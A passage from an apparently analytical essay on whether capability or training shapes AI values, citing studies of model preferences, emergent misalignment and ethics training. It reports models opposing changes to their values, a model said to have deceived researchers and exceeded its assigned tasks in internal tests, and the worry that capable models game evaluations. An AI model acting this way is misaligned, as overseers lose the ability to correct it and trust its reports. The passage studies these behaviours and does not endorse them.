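Häggström replies that the program could consider that thought without accepting it. It would judge any new goal by its only standard, winning at Go, and by that standard, giving up Go to protect people would usually be a mistake. An outside threat or offer could change that, for instance if a stronger machine promised it more victories in return for adopting a new goal.

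Häggström is persuasive about a machine with one clear, fixed goal. Even in humans, understanding ethics doesn't guarantee caring about it, since a skilled con artist can know exactly how much a victim will suffer and still go ahead. But Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes reconsider even their most important goals. Häggström thinks this is partly because people don't know exactly what their final goals are. If an AI's goals were similarly unclear, it might revise them too, for better or worse.

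### What one brilliant criminal can show

A single case such as Theodore Kaczynski's shows that a highly intelligent person can have destructive aims, but not how often this happens. A moral realist could also still hold that the decisive moral insight requires far more intelligence than any human has.

The orthogonality thesis has a similar limit, because it is only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, rightly criticizes people for sliding from this modest claim to the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely. To estimate how likely it is, we need to know how developers build AI systems and what goals result.

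Even if we knew how common destructive aims were among gifted people, the figure wouldn't apply to AI in the same way. If 1 in 1,000 gifted people were murderous, the other 999 could help stop that person. But ten thousand copies of one AI system would probably all have the same aims, good or bad.

### Preferences in current AI models

Today's large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them further to behave well. They may therefore have absorbed more human values than a machine with one simple goal, such as calculating pi, but they are not copies of human brains.

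Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made the models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ, which measures how much a model favors it, and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. In their statistical model, the chance of choosing x over y is:

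P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given number of standard deviations. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and the square root is also 1, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of more capable models better, which means their preferences were more coherent. Another sign of coherence is the absence of cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent. Coherent preferences aren't necessarily decent, since someone who always prefers cruelty is also coherent.

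The models' preferences were mixed. More capable models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force, with some exceptions. Models moderately favored other kinds of power, with no clear trend by ability. But more capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed, as Bostrom's theory would predict. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made choices that implied it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

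These were answers to hypothetical questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. As in studies of gifted people, greater ability may not be the cause of the trends, because more capable models usually learn from more text and their developers may train them more thoroughly to behave well. Different models' preferences also became more alike as ability rose, and the researchers suspect this happened because the models learned from much of the same text.

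OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the idea that more capable models always behave better. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, but that in internal tests it reportedly tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release the model. The case doesn't show that greater ability caused the bad behavior, because the model's training may have differed too.

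### Whether ability or training explains the differences

A better way to separate the two is to change a model's training while leaving its general ability much the same. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where extra training on one narrow kind of material makes a model misbehave on many unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to give bad advice in one field might start giving harmful answers about others.

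Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and behave better elsewhere, but found no strong examples. The model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterward. What a model has learned earlier therefore seems to affect how widely the narrow training worsens its behavior.

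Training can also improve behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested older versions of Claude, the company's AI model, in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training the model on conversations in which it advised users about difficult ethical situations reduced its own misbehavior on the test to about zero.

The researchers also used documents about Claude's constitution, which Anthropic treats as the final authority on how the model should behave. Together with stories about AIs acting admirably, these documents cut misbehavior by more than two thirds. Neither the documents nor the advice closely resembled the test, so the models had probably learned something more general than how to answer the test correctly.

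Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences directly, by training it to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in new situations.

These experiments suggest that training explains differences in models' values better than ability does. In each, researchers changed what a model learned without trying to make it more intelligent, and its behavior or preferences changed substantially. The opposite experiment, raising a model's ability without changing its training, is hard to design because models gain ability mainly through training.

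When Anthropic's researchers trained a model on dilemmas much like those in the test, its test score improved, but it did no better on separate automated audits. As with the clever children who took Terman's attitude tests, a more capable AI might be better at recognizing which answers score well, which would make a good score weaker evidence of good values.
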